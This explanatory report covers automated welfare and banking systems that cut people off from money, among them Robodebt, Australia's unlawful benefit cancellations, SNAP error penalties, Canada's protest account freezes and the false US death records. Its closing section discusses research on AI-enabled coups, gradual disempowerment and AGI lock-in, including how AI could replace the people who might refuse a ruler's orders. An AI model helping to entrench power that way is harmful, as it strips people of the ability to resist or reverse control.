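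Regulators can act for people who never complain. The US consumer regulator won payments for more than a million Wells Fargo customers without requiring each of them to prove anything. It can also demand internal records, which solves the problem of evidence. But customers can't make a regulator take up their case or stop it from ending an order early, as the US regulator did with Wells Fargo.

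## Why do defective systems keep running after the fault is known?

In most of the disputes described so far, claimants had to prove that something was wrong. But sometimes officials knew about a fault or had a written warning of it, and people still kept losing money for months or years, which is lock-in on a small scale. Ordinary means changed most of these systems, but only after long delays.

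### Robodebt: the advice that officials hid

Before Robodebt began, the Australian government had reason to doubt that it was legal. The Department of Human Services paid benefits and wanted to recover overpayments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit policy. In 2014 Social Services had legal advice that income averaging might not comply with benefit law. The dates below come mostly from *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's federal National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC).

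| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers advise that averaging may conflict with the law |
| February 2015 | The social services minister, Scott Morrison, lets Human Services develop the proposal |
| 25 March 2015 | A Cabinet committee approves it as a budget measure |
| Late 2016 | Critics publicly question the scheme's accuracy and legality |
| January 2017 | Human Services pauses the scheme to improve it |
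| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman concludes that it complies with the law, and it resumes |
| 2018 | The head of Human Services raises doubts about its legality with the department's chief counsel |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging do not comply with the law |
| November 2019 | The scheme ends |

The Cabinet committee received 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The paper that contained Robodebt mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. A royal commission found in 2023 that these omissions were apt to mislead Cabinet.

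The second chance to stop the scheme came in 2017, when the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, looked into it. According to the royal commission, the Ombudsman's office received a document with a false explanation attached. The explanation was that Human Services had changed its plans for averaging after Social Services objected in 2015, so Social Services no longer thought the law had to change, and that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal. The instructions to the lawyers who wrote that advice would have shown that the last claim was false, but officials withheld them. They did supply a newer legal opinion, but the royal commission found that it was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer who gave it had influenced it.

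The royal commission referred six people to NACC, five officials and Morrison, who had since been prime minister. In March 2026 NACC found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the submission to the Cabinet committee. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC concluded that the other four, Catherine Halbert, Annette Musolino, Kathryn Campbell and Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

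Those findings are narrow. NACC found that Withnell misled officials in another department, not that he misled Cabinet directly. It decided on the balance of probabilities, and it referred neither case to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Courts cannot use key admissions that people made during the investigation. NACC examined only certain events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, so someone it cleared of corruption may still have handled the scheme badly.

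Concealment mattered because both Cabinet and the Ombudsman relied on the departments for their information. The scheme was already on pause in early 2017, and an accurate account of the 2014 advice might have ended it two and a half years earlier. Instead, Human Services could point to an independent review that had found nothing unlawful. But concealment doesn't explain everything, because tribunals were rejecting averaging in individual cases and by 2018 the head of the department had doubts herself. Ending the scheme still required someone with authority to get a firm legal answer and act on it.

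### A law that changed and software that did not

A fault can last even when nobody hides it. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. Each failure without a valid reason earns a demerit. After five demerits and an interview, a person can enter the "penalty zone", where a first failure costs one week's payment and a second costs two. After a third, the person loses the benefit and must wait four weeks before reapplying.

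Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose these penalties on anyone without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. Someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon, for example, might deserve to keep her benefit. But the software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, and officials did not consider whether the penalty was appropriate, as the law now required.

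The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how this happened. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had asked for the change, thinking it would only bring the law closer to existing practice. Its policy team assumed its lawyers understood the automation, and its lawyers assumed the policy team understood the amendment. Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, asked what removing "must" would mean and called a meeting on it "critically important". It raised no further concerns after DEWR assured it that nothing would change.

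Ordinary quality checks could not have caught the error. DEWR tested whether its software followed its business rules, but the Ombudsman found no assurance that DEWR tested the software against the law. Services Australia checked whether decisions had legal support, but assumed that automated decisions did.

#### Ten months from warning to pause

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice on it and received a draft in March 2024. By the time it paused the cancellations on 4 July, it had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people. If the cancellations came at a steady rate, roughly 350 of those people lost their payments after the first warning. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped in September, but thought it knew enough to do so by March. He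 wrote that DEWR, by waiting, appeared to have passed the risk on to job seekers.

DEWR did not publicly announce the pause at the time. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) learned of it at a briefing on 27 November 2024, according to its *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024).

Another 45 people lost payments automatically after the secretary, DEWR's most senior official, had decided to pause cancellations, evidently because the order did not reach every part of the software. Their cases came under a different section of the law, which ends a person's benefit if they don't get back in touch with employment services within four weeks of DEWR suspending their payment. DEWR paused cancellations under this section on 24 September 2024. The 45 cases probably came after that date, because this rule had been ending more than 80,000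 payments a year, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). At that rate, it would have ended about 18,000 payments, not 45, between the July and September pauses.

The total number of unlawful cancellations is disputed. The Point (2026) cites an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a group of community legal centres, of about 310,000 between 2020 and 2024. At 80,000 cancellations a year, the total over four years would be 320,000, so the estimate seems to include nearly every cancellation. The Ombudsman's count of 964 covers only cancellations for persistent failures after the 2022 amendment.

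#### Repairs that caused new errors

The same software had other faults. In April 2020 DEWR's technical staff found that it had been keeping some people in the penalty zone for too long since 2018. DEWR did not release fixes for this error and a similar one until August and September 2023, after they had affected 1,165 people. In a September 2023 brief, DEWR told its minister of "multiple bugs" and asked him to approve a temporary measure to prevent more wrong penalties. The fixes then caused a third error, which led to 99 incorrect penalties for 73 people.

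This may help explain the slow repairs, since an agency has some reason to be careful if a correction can create new wrong penalties. The agency could still have stopped imposing penalties in the meantime. A review by the consulting firm Deloitte found in June 2025 that the system had become increasingly unstable and that nobody could give assurance about its decisions.

The 2022 law also required DEWR's secretary to issue protections for people dealing with automated employment services, covering matters such as fairness, bias and privacy. After the Robodebt royal commission, DEWR delayed the protections to make them consistent with wider government reforms. The Ombudsman objected that the secretary could have issued them and revised them later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, more than four years after the law passed.

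#### Compensation and restart

The first round of compensation was small. The Point reports that the government had paid 604 people A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. Four weeks of the main unemployment benefit at its lowest rate came to about A$1,430, so people seem to have received little more than the payments they had missed. In a second report, published on 9 December 2025, the Ombudsman found that DEWR's approach to putting things right was not fair and reasonable. He also wanted compensation to reflect stress and trauma, according to *Vague and incoherent*, a summary of the report by the Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that concerned the department. In October 2026 DEWR began inviting people to claim under a broader scheme, which can cover non-financial loss.

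Parts of the framework are running again. According to DEWR, on 26 October 2026 it resumed cancelling benefits for people who do not get back in touch within four weeks and suspending benefits for people who refuse work. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports advocates' objection that the government has not shown how it fixed the earlier unlawful decisions. The type of cancellation that affected the 964 people is due to return in early 2027, with a human decision-maker considering each person's circumstances.

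### Penalties for paying too much

An agency has less reason to look for wrongful cutoffs if they cost it nothing and overpayments cost it a great deal. US states will soon be in that position with the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food aid. The federal government has always paid the full cost of the benefits. Under a 2025 tax and spending law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of that cost.

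The error rate is the percentage of benefit money paid above or below the correct amount. It is mostly a measure of mistakes, not fraud. The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, according to Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, and the errors came to $10.1 billion, according to Richardson's *USDA* (2026). The state's share rises in steps:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Yearly bill for a state that issues $2 billion |
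|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% | $100 million |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% | $200 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $300 million |

In this example, a state that lowered its error rate from 10.1% to 9.9% would correct only $4 million in payments but save $100 million.

The charges start in October 2027. Nine states already have error rates low enough to owe nothing in the first year, according to *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026). The think tank Brookings calculated that 35 states could have to pay if the charges were based on their 2025 error rates. Congress let states with especially high error rates delay the charges for up to two years. CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* criticises this as unfair to states that make fewer errors.

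Underpayments count towards the rate, so the law gives states a reason to correct some mistakes that hurt families. But the rate leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away. The government measures those errors separately, and they do not affect the state's share.

Suppose $200 million of the $2 billion is wrong, a rate of exactly 10%. Families with irregular earnings receive $100 million of the benefits, and $30 million of that is wrong. If the state made its paperwork so demanding that all these families dropped out, its error rate would fall to 8.9% (170 ÷ 1,900) and its bill would fall from $300 million to $190 million, even though most of the money those families had received was correctly paid.

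#### The AI tools states are buying

States are responding partly by buying software. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes the systems as untested and the spending as running to millions of dollars. Blake summarises an investigation by the reporter Rebecca Plevin for Proof News, which covered four states:

| State | Tool | Reported cost | Reported result |
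|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiCARA, which uses AI and fixed rules to check cases before approval | Not given | $150,000 in possible errors from 17,500 reviews in three months |
| Nevada | SAS software that gives possible errors a risk score | About $1 million | $130,000 in monthly overpayments found during the first two months |
| West Virginia | The same SAS software | Nearly $900,000 | Not fully operational until early 2027 |
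| Florida | Machine learning to find errors | $4 million approved | None yet |

Michigan's tool found less than $9 in possible errors per case reviewed. Some of these may not have been real errors, and the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. The ACLU of Michigan has asked for evidence that the tool works, especially on complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Nevada says its system has not led to any wrongful denials or delays. The results for Nevada come from SAS, which sells the software and has promoted it to states as a "must-have" in view of the coming charges.

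Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all say that staff will make the decisions. These food-aid tools could also help families, because an error found before approval can't turn into a debt later. No published evidence shows a state keeping a tool that it knows to be faulty. But a state that finds in 2028 that its tool wrongly flags too many cases would have to either keep using it or switch it off and risk a much larger bill.

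### When an agency can no longer do the work another way

Stopping a system is also harder if nobody is left to do its job. In Indiana, local caseworkers were the obvious alternative to the failing system, but the IBM contract had moved most of the welfare agency's staff to call centres. The state got out of the contract after three years, but then had to fight IBM in court.

Idaho's problem was closer to dependence on a vendor's product. After the court ruled on the secret manual, the publisher of the state's assessment tool stopped working with Idaho. The state could not just edit the tool and keep using it, and more than two years later it still had no replacement.

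Neither case shows a vendor refusing to repair a known error, and good public evidence of that is hard to find. An agency can also depend on software it controls. DEWR had the authority to change its system but took years to make some repairs, and in June 2026 the government took the system offline for several months (Garbutt-Young, *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*).

Australia is now paying to restore the human judgment that its software left out. The government has set aside A$44 million, mostly for human decision-makers but also for repairs and some compensation. Duggan, DEWR's secretary, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the paused penalties would resume only when he was satisfied that they were lawful. The delay is good for claimants because they keep their benefits while DEWR recruits and trains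 staff. In Indiana, by contrast, families went without help while the state worked out what to do.

### What stopped these systems, and how long it took

The main evidence against calling any of this lock-in is that governments and banks did pause, change or end almost all of these systems. The time it took varied enormously:

| System | When the fault was known | When it stopped or changed | Delay | What led to the change |
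|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice, 2014 | November 2019 | About 5 years | Advice from the Solicitor-General |
| Australian penalty-zone error | April 2020 | August–September 2023 | Over 3 years | DEWR's own checks in July 2023 |
| Australian cancellations | September 2023 | July 2024 | Almost 10 months | Advice from outside lawyers |
| Bank of America's fraud filter | September 2020 | June 2021 | Over 8 months | A court injunction |
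| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Pilot ended August 2023 | November 2023 | About 3 months | The city's own test results |
| UK child benefit checks | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 | 2–4 weeks | HMRC's response to visible errors |

The starting points are not strictly comparable, because a lawyer's doubt in 2014 was weaker evidence than thousands of families in Britain showing that they had never left the country. Still, the two quickest changes both relied on something used before. Amsterdam could go back to its caseworkers, and HMRC could restore a payroll check from its pilot and continue with a modified scheme. Robodebt was harder to repair because its savings depended on raising debts without establishing what people had earned in each fortnight, so making it lawful meant giving up much of those savings.

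Repairs that need more staff can also take years. Missouri said it lacked the resources to fix its food aid phone lines, and the lawsuit over them was back in the trial court after more than four years.

These cases also can't show how often faulty systems get corrected, because the table omits those that nobody has exposed. DEWR's lawyers found the unlawful cancellations by chance, while working on a different question. For the 17 months before that, the framework had no known legal fault in how it cancelled payments.

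## When have governments used access to money to punish or control people?

In the cases so far, agencies and banks cut people off by mistake, though some institutions were slow to stop. Governments have also cut people off on purpose, to make them end a protest, pay a debt, leave the country or drop a prosecution. A lower rate of false positives would not help in these cases, because the government cut off the people it meant to. These cases turn on whether the government had a good reason and the legal power to target them.

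### Canada: protesters' bank accounts

For about three weeks in early 2022, protesters filled the centre of Ottawa, many of them in large trucks. Most opposed Covid restrictions, and some had other complaints against Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. Trucks also blocked border crossings to the United States. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988, according to *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal* (Bronskill, 2026).

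An emergency order the next day told banks and other financial firms to stop dealing with anyone who took part in the banned protests, directly or indirectly. Banks needed no court order, and customers could not sue them for complying. The federal police gave banks the names of protest leaders and of people who refused to move their trucks, and the banks searched their records for matches. Banks also had to decide for themselves whether they held a participant's money, so they could freeze an account without getting a name from the police. National Magazine reports that banks also had to pass protesters' financial information to the police and the intelligence service.

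Banks froze more than 250 accounts holding about C$8 million. Anyone who shared an account with a protester lost access too. On 21 February, after clearing the streets, police began telling banks that the people on their list no longer seemed to be taking part. Most accounts reopened within days, and the government ended the emergency on 23 February. The order gave customers no procedure for getting off the list, so they had to wait for the police and the government to act.

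Canada's government called its measures targeted, proportional and time-limited. A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal standard for using the Emergencies Act, but the courts have so far disagreed. In January 2024 Judge Richard Mosley ruled that there had been no national emergency. He also found that the government had violated the rights of people whose accounts the banks froze, JURIST (2024) reported. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026. It found that the rules on freezing accounts and sharing information breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026).

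On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal. The government accuses the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", as quoted in The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). That objection is reasonable for the declaration of an emergency, since ministers had to decide before they knew how the blockades would end, but it applies less to whether banks should have handed over customers' data without a warrant. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which brought one of the cases, accepts that governments need such powers "in extreme circumstances", according to CCLA's *Emergencies Act Case* (2026). The legality of the freezes, which lasted about a week, is still not settled more than four years later.

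### China: the courts' list of debtors

China's national social credit system consists mostly of separate records and blacklists. It does not give each citizen a single score for their behaviour, as many people believe, though some cities have tested points schemes and the payment company Ant runs a private score called Sesame Credit. The blacklist with the clearest effect on individuals' money is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who do not obey court judgments.

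The list began in 2013 under the court's own rules. A judge can add someone who has lost a case and refuses to pay despite being able to, hides assets or fails to report them. No one is supposed to be listed just for being too poor to pay, though a court can't always tell a poor debtor from one who has hidden money. Judges can also restrict a debtor's spending, whether or not the debtor is on the list. These restrictions bar debtors from flying, taking most high-speed trains, staying in expensive hotels, buying property and sending their children to high-fee private schools.

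Suppose a man ignores a Chinese court's order to pay a supplier 80,000 yuan. A judge puts him on a list of defaulters and restricts his spending. When he tries to book a flight, the booking system checks his identity number against the court's data and refuses the ticket, without the airline making any decision about him. A bank in another province sees the listing and turns down his loan application. In 2016, 44 national bodies agreed to penalize people on the list, which extended the effects to public-sector jobs and some licences.

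He can get off the list by paying, or by carrying out a settlement with the supplier, and the court must then delete his name within three working days. Some listings expire after two years, but a listing for refusing to pay has no fixed end. If he thinks the listing is wrong, he can ask the court to correct it and then appeal to a higher court, but he stays on the list in the meantime. The Supreme People's Court reported about 2.46 million new listings and 2.82 million removals in 2024, the first time in a decade that removals exceeded new listings. These figures count listings, and one person can have several.

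Officials justify the list by saying that winning a lawsuit is worth little if the loser can ignore the ruling. That aim is reasonable, and courts in many countries seize wages and bank accounts for the same purpose. The Chinese rules go further by pressuring debtors in ways that don't directly collect money, and some of that pressure falls on their children. But the list has written criteria and a known way to get off it, which the Canadian order did not have.

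### Henan: a health code used against bank customers

In April 2022, several small rural banks in China's Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings online. Police later blamed a criminal gang that had taken control of the banks. In June, customers who tried to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money found that their Covid health codes had turned red. People had to show the code on a phone app to use public transport and enter buildings, and a red code could mean quarantine.

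The city's disciplinary authorities reported on 22 June that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Two officials in the city's Covid control team, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, had ordered the codes without authority, and three other people, including staff from the city's data bureau and a data company, had carried out the order. Feng lost his posts, Zhang was demoted, and the other three received demerits.

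Only 446 of the depositors had scanned a code on entering Zhengzhou. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone sent them. So the officials picked a group, and the software then turned a depositor's code red after a scan, even if they were hundreds of kilometres away.

The banks had already frozen depositors' money, and the red codes made it harder for depositors to complain in person about losing it. The city accepted no public health justification for the codes, and its report treated the affair as an abuse by a few officials. More senior people may have known, but the report did not establish that. After a large protest in Zhengzhou on 10 July ended in violence, the authorities began repaying depositors in stages, starting with the smallest accounts.

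The punishments came within about ten days of the first complaints. The abuse was unusually easy to spot because many depositors knew each other from online groups and could compare what their phones showed. A person whose bank account is closed without explanation normally has nobody to compare experiences with.

### United States: living immigrants recorded as dead

When the US Social Security Administration enters a date of death in a person's Social Security record, its software copies the entry to the Death Master File. Banks, employers and government agencies use this file to avoid paying or lending to someone using a dead person's identity.

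On 7 April 2025 Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, sent two memos to Leland Dudek, the acting head of Social Security. She asked him to stop convicted criminals and suspected terrorists who were in the country illegally from using their Social Security numbers with banks, employers and other institutions. The agency then recorded 6,231 living immigrants as dead. It later confirmed to its inspector general that Dudek had directed it to do so, according to SSA OIG (2025).

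A more detailed account comes from Jeremiah Schofield, a former senior executive at the agency. Two Democratic senators attached his whistleblower disclosure to a letter to one of the officials he accuses (Blumenthal and Warren, 2026). He alleges that agency lawyers told his office it would be illegal to enter deaths without evidence, and that his office refused. By his account, Scott Coulter, the chief information officer, then demanded that his own staff finish the job that day and mentioned calls from the White House. Coulter had come to the agency with DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. Schofield says someone in Coulter's office gave all the immigrants the same date of death, 8 March 2025, which appeared in the Death Master File the next morning.

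These are allegations, partly from anonymous colleagues, but the inspector general's letter supports the basic facts. Dudek has also acknowledged hearing legal concerns. He responded by replacing "death" with "ineligible" in the file's name because, as he put it, "death is a state of ineligibility" (*Trump officials planned to mark 2.7 million living people as dead*, a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald).

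The government gave two reasons for choosing these people. In Axios's *Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool* (2025), a White House official said they were on a terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records. Homeland Security told the agency that their parole, a temporary permission to stay in the country, had ended. Both reasons could apply to the same person, but the list included a 13-year-old, and staff who checked some of the youngest people on it found no sign of crimes. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to two people familiar with the plan, the aim was to make the immigrants leave.

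Someone recorded as dead can expect to lose their bank account, credit cards and benefits, and their employer can no longer verify their Social Security number. Nobody has published how many of the 6,231 immigrants whom the Social Security Administration recorded as dead lost accounts or jobs. To correct the record, they had to go to a Social Security office and prove that they were alive. Nearly three dozen had done so by 18 April, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*. That is under 1% of the 6,231, perhaps because immigrants afraid of deportation were reluctant to visit a government office.

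In early June 2025 the agency removed all the false death markers. On 23 June it began adding a different marker for people who may have received their Social Security number properly but have no current immigration status. Banks that check such a number would see it as "unverified". An unnamed official told the New York Times that this would achieve the same goal, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security ‘Resurrects’ Immigrants From Death List; Benefits Still Blocked*. The new marker doesn't falsely record anyone as dead, but people may still lose their bank accounts because of it. The inspector general decided not to investigate further.

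#### The list of 2.7 million

Schofield also alleges that in late April 2025 Homeland Security sent a second list of people to record as dead, with 2.7 million names. A colleague checked a random sample of 25 and found that all were alive and only two seemed to need further investigation of their immigration status. The sample is small, but if it was random, probably at least 2 million people on the list were in the country lawfully.

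According to Schofield, Jon Koval, a DOGE official, explained on a speakerphone call that people marked as dead would either find life so difficult that they left the country or go to a Social Security office for help, where immigration officers could detain them. Koval did not respond to the Post's requests for comment. Homeland Security did not answer questions about the plan but defended sharing information between agencies as a way to find violent criminals and see which benefits immigrants use. Social Security denies adding the 2.7 million names to the death file, and Schofield knew of no such entries when he left in October 2025.

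The agency has since changed the same database on a much larger scale for a different stated purpose, preventing fraud. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) announced 17 million added dates of death and about 25 million updates to missing citizenship information. Most of those deaths are presumably real, but if one date in a thousand were mistakenly added for a living person, 17,000 people would face the same problems as the immigrants.

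### Sanctions on judges in The Hague

The International Criminal Court (ICC), based in the Netherlands, tries people for war crimes and other serious offences. In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order allowing sanctions on its staff. By December the US had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors. Most had worked on arrest warrants for Israeli leaders or on an investigation that included alleged crimes by American troops in Afghanistan.

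The US justifies the sanctions by arguing that neither it nor Israel has joined the court, so the court has no authority over their citizens. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused two judges of trying to investigate or prosecute Israelis "without Israel's consent" (Rubio (2025), in *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel*). The court's supporters reply that it can try crimes committed on the territory of its members, whatever the nationality of the accused. The sanctions punish judges for how they ruled, whichever side is right about the court's authority.

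The order bans Americans and American companies from providing services to a sanctioned person. That includes Visa and Mastercard, so the judges lost most of their credit cards, even in Europe. International card systems handled two-thirds of card payments in the euro area in early 2024, according to Agence Europe. In *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge’s daily life into a nightmare* (Corlin, 2026), Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, says the American company Expedia cancelled his hotel booking in France within hours.

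Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that European banks mostly do not have to obey US sanctions but may fear for their business in the United States. Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge, told members of the European Parliament that a European bank she had used for decades announced it was closing her account the day after the US sanctioned her. Other banks sometimes reject her payments automatically, even when both banks are European and the payment is in euros (*Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty*). Sanctions screening worked as intended here, since the software correctly recognised her name. Any mistake lies in a bank's decision to apply another country's list more widely than the law requires.

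On 9 October 2026 the US sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. Rubio promised to cut off the court's resources, "crippling its ability to operate" (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Trump administration sanctions International Criminal Court*). According to a court official cited in the Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), over 90% of the court's work depended directly or indirectly on American companies in early 2025.

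The US has issued temporary licences that allow some dealings to continue. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions* that the court's Dutch bank, ABN Amro, could face heavy penalties if it still serves the court once the sanctions take effect in April 2027. But the court may have less time. The Hague Insider reported in *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026) that the Dutch government had only weeks to find another way to make international payments, and on 2 December Amnesty International USA warned in *EU* (2026) that the court could soon lose basic banking services. Amnesty wants the EU to give the court access to the European Central Bank.

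The EU also has a "blocking statute", which forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the European Commission to activate it for the court before the licence runs out. This would give a bank a legal reason to keep serving the judges, but the bank would then have to choose between a European penalty and an American one.

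Three of the judges are suing the US government, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. So far the successful challenges have come from Americans who work with the court, and none has restored a judge's bank account. Two law professors won an injunction because the sanctions violated their right to free speech, and a prosecutor obtained a licence to keep working on a case about Darfur.

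### How one entry spreads

In each case somebody changed a record in one place, and other people or systems acted on it without considering the person again:

| Case | Record that changed | What acted on it | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Police list of names | Banks searching their customer records | Police and the cabinet |
| Chinese debtors | Court database | Ticket systems, lenders and agencies | The courts |
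| Henan | City's health-code data | Phone apps and the staff who checked them | City officials |
| US death records | Date of death | Banks, employers and benefit agencies | Social Security |
| ICC judges | US sanctions list | Card companies, banks and online services | The US government or a US court |

When a pensioner dies, one entry on a shared list can stop her payments and prevent thieves from borrowing in her name, without her family having to contact dozens of organisations. Banks can rely on the list instead of investigating each death. Because they do, a government can also cut someone off with one entry, without having to persuade each bank that the person deserves it.

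Removing the entry at its source may not undo all the effects. Suppose ten organisations have copied an entry, and each has an independent 95% chance of correcting its copy when the original is removed. The chance that all ten do so is about 60% (0.95 to the tenth power). A correction also doesn't reopen an account that a bank has already closed. According to American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks*, Americans wrongly recorded as dead can normally get an official notice to show banks and insurers, but the Social Security Administration did not appear likely to issue one to the immigrants.

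None of these cases required AI. Police officers chose the Canadian names, a judge decides each Chinese listing, and the US government named the ICC judges one by one. The software mostly matched names and copied records, which decades-old systems can do. Automation meant that the orders could be carried out faster and that fewer people had to agree to them. At Social Security, one office refused to enter the false deaths, but another entered them. If each bank had needed an official to present evidence about each customer, the plan would have required far more people, and some would probably have refused too.

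## Could automated control of money become hard to reverse?

Agencies have often found faulty payment software hard to change, but there is no documented case of a government making itself impossible to remove by controlling people's money. Several researchers argue that AI could let rulers do without the people who carry out their orders. They write mostly about soldiers and officials, so anyone making the argument about money has to assemble it from their work and from history.

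### Four degrees of lock-in

| Degree | What keeps it in place | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Costly software | The agency lacks the money, staff or time to change it | Australia's benefit penalty software, in which a known error lasted over three years |
| Resistant institution | Officials hide the fault or gain from leaving it alone | Robodebt, which raised debts for years after lawyers first doubted its legality |
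| Irremovable government | No election, court or rival can replace the rulers | None that resulted from control of money |
| Indefinite order | Nothing can change it, even after its founders die | None of any kind |

Countries don't pass through these as stages. A state can use bad software for a decade and still hold free elections, and the software in a dictatorship can work well. China's Communist Party had governed for 64 years before the courts began their list of debtors, so the list can't explain the party's hold on power.

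How hard these controls are to reverse also depends on who wants to reverse them. American voters can replace a government that sanctions foreign judges or records living immigrants as dead. The judges and most of those immigrants cannot vote in American elections, so they already face a government they cannot remove, although they can sue or hope for a change of policy.

### The argument and where it comes from

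The argument that control of money could help produce an irremovable government has five premises:

1. Rulers have needed many people to enforce their orders, and those people could refuse.
2. AI can replace them.
3. Control of money reaches an opponent's food, housing, lawyers and organising.
4. Appeals can run through the same controlled systems.
5. The people who could reverse the system come to depend on it.

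Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case for the first two. They argue that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. A ruler with sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people with systems loyal to him alone. He could also take legal powers that governments now leave unused because they lack staff, and use them selectively against opponents. None of the report's illustrative scenarios depends on cutting off anyone's money.

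Jan Kulveit and colleagues raise a related worry that doesn't involve a coup. In their 2025 work on "gradual disempowerment", they argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, because it would no longer need their labour. Their argument concerns the state's income and doesn't depend on anyone freezing an account. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such arguments, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, since people who were losing their incomes might strike, riot or vote to stop AI's advance.

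*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is about what could happen once someone had that much power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) They argue that an institution run by AI could store its goals exactly, correct any copying errors and enforce those goals for millions of years. The careers-advice group 80,000 Hours calls the paper the most extensive discussion it has seen of how a ruler could entrench control with AI. The group's own overview of "stable totalitarianism" focuses on surveillance, weapons and AI that carries on a dictator's aims after his death. Neither work's argument depends on control of payments.

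### People who could refuse

Bank staff have sometimes refused orders at decisive moments. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops seized the government quarter in Berlin. Germany's central bank would not give him money without an authorised signature, senior civil servants ignored his orders, and workers held a general strike. Kapp gave up within days.

Refusal worked less well in Russia in 1917. State Bank employees refused to release funds to the new Bolshevik government, but it sent armed men and got the money within weeks. Often hardly anyone refuses. From 1938, German officials required Jews with more than 5,000 Reichsmarks in property to register it. They also blocked many Jews' bank accounts, so that the owners could withdraw only a fixed allowance without permission. Clerks did this work on paper, and most cooperated.

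Rulers have depended on other people, but this gave less protection than the premise implies. Refusal seems to have worked best when many people refused at once and the ruler was not yet secure.

Ordinary people may also have had this kind of leverage for only a short part of history. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, suggests that it grew with industrialisation, which gathered workers in cities where they could strike and made states dependent on a broad tax base. If that is right, AI could do great harm by returning people to the weak position most of their ancestors were in, even without creating a new kind of tyranny.

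### Whether AI can replace them

For blocking payments, much of the replacement happened long ago, when banks began matching customers against government lists by computer.

An order that needs fewer people is less likely to meet a refusal. As a rough calculation, if an order needs 60 people and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 5% (0.95 to the power of 60). If it needs only three people, the chance is about 86%. Real refusals are not independent, since people often refuse when they see others do it. One refusal also stops an order only if nobody else can do the job, and somebody else could in the case of the false deaths at Social Security.

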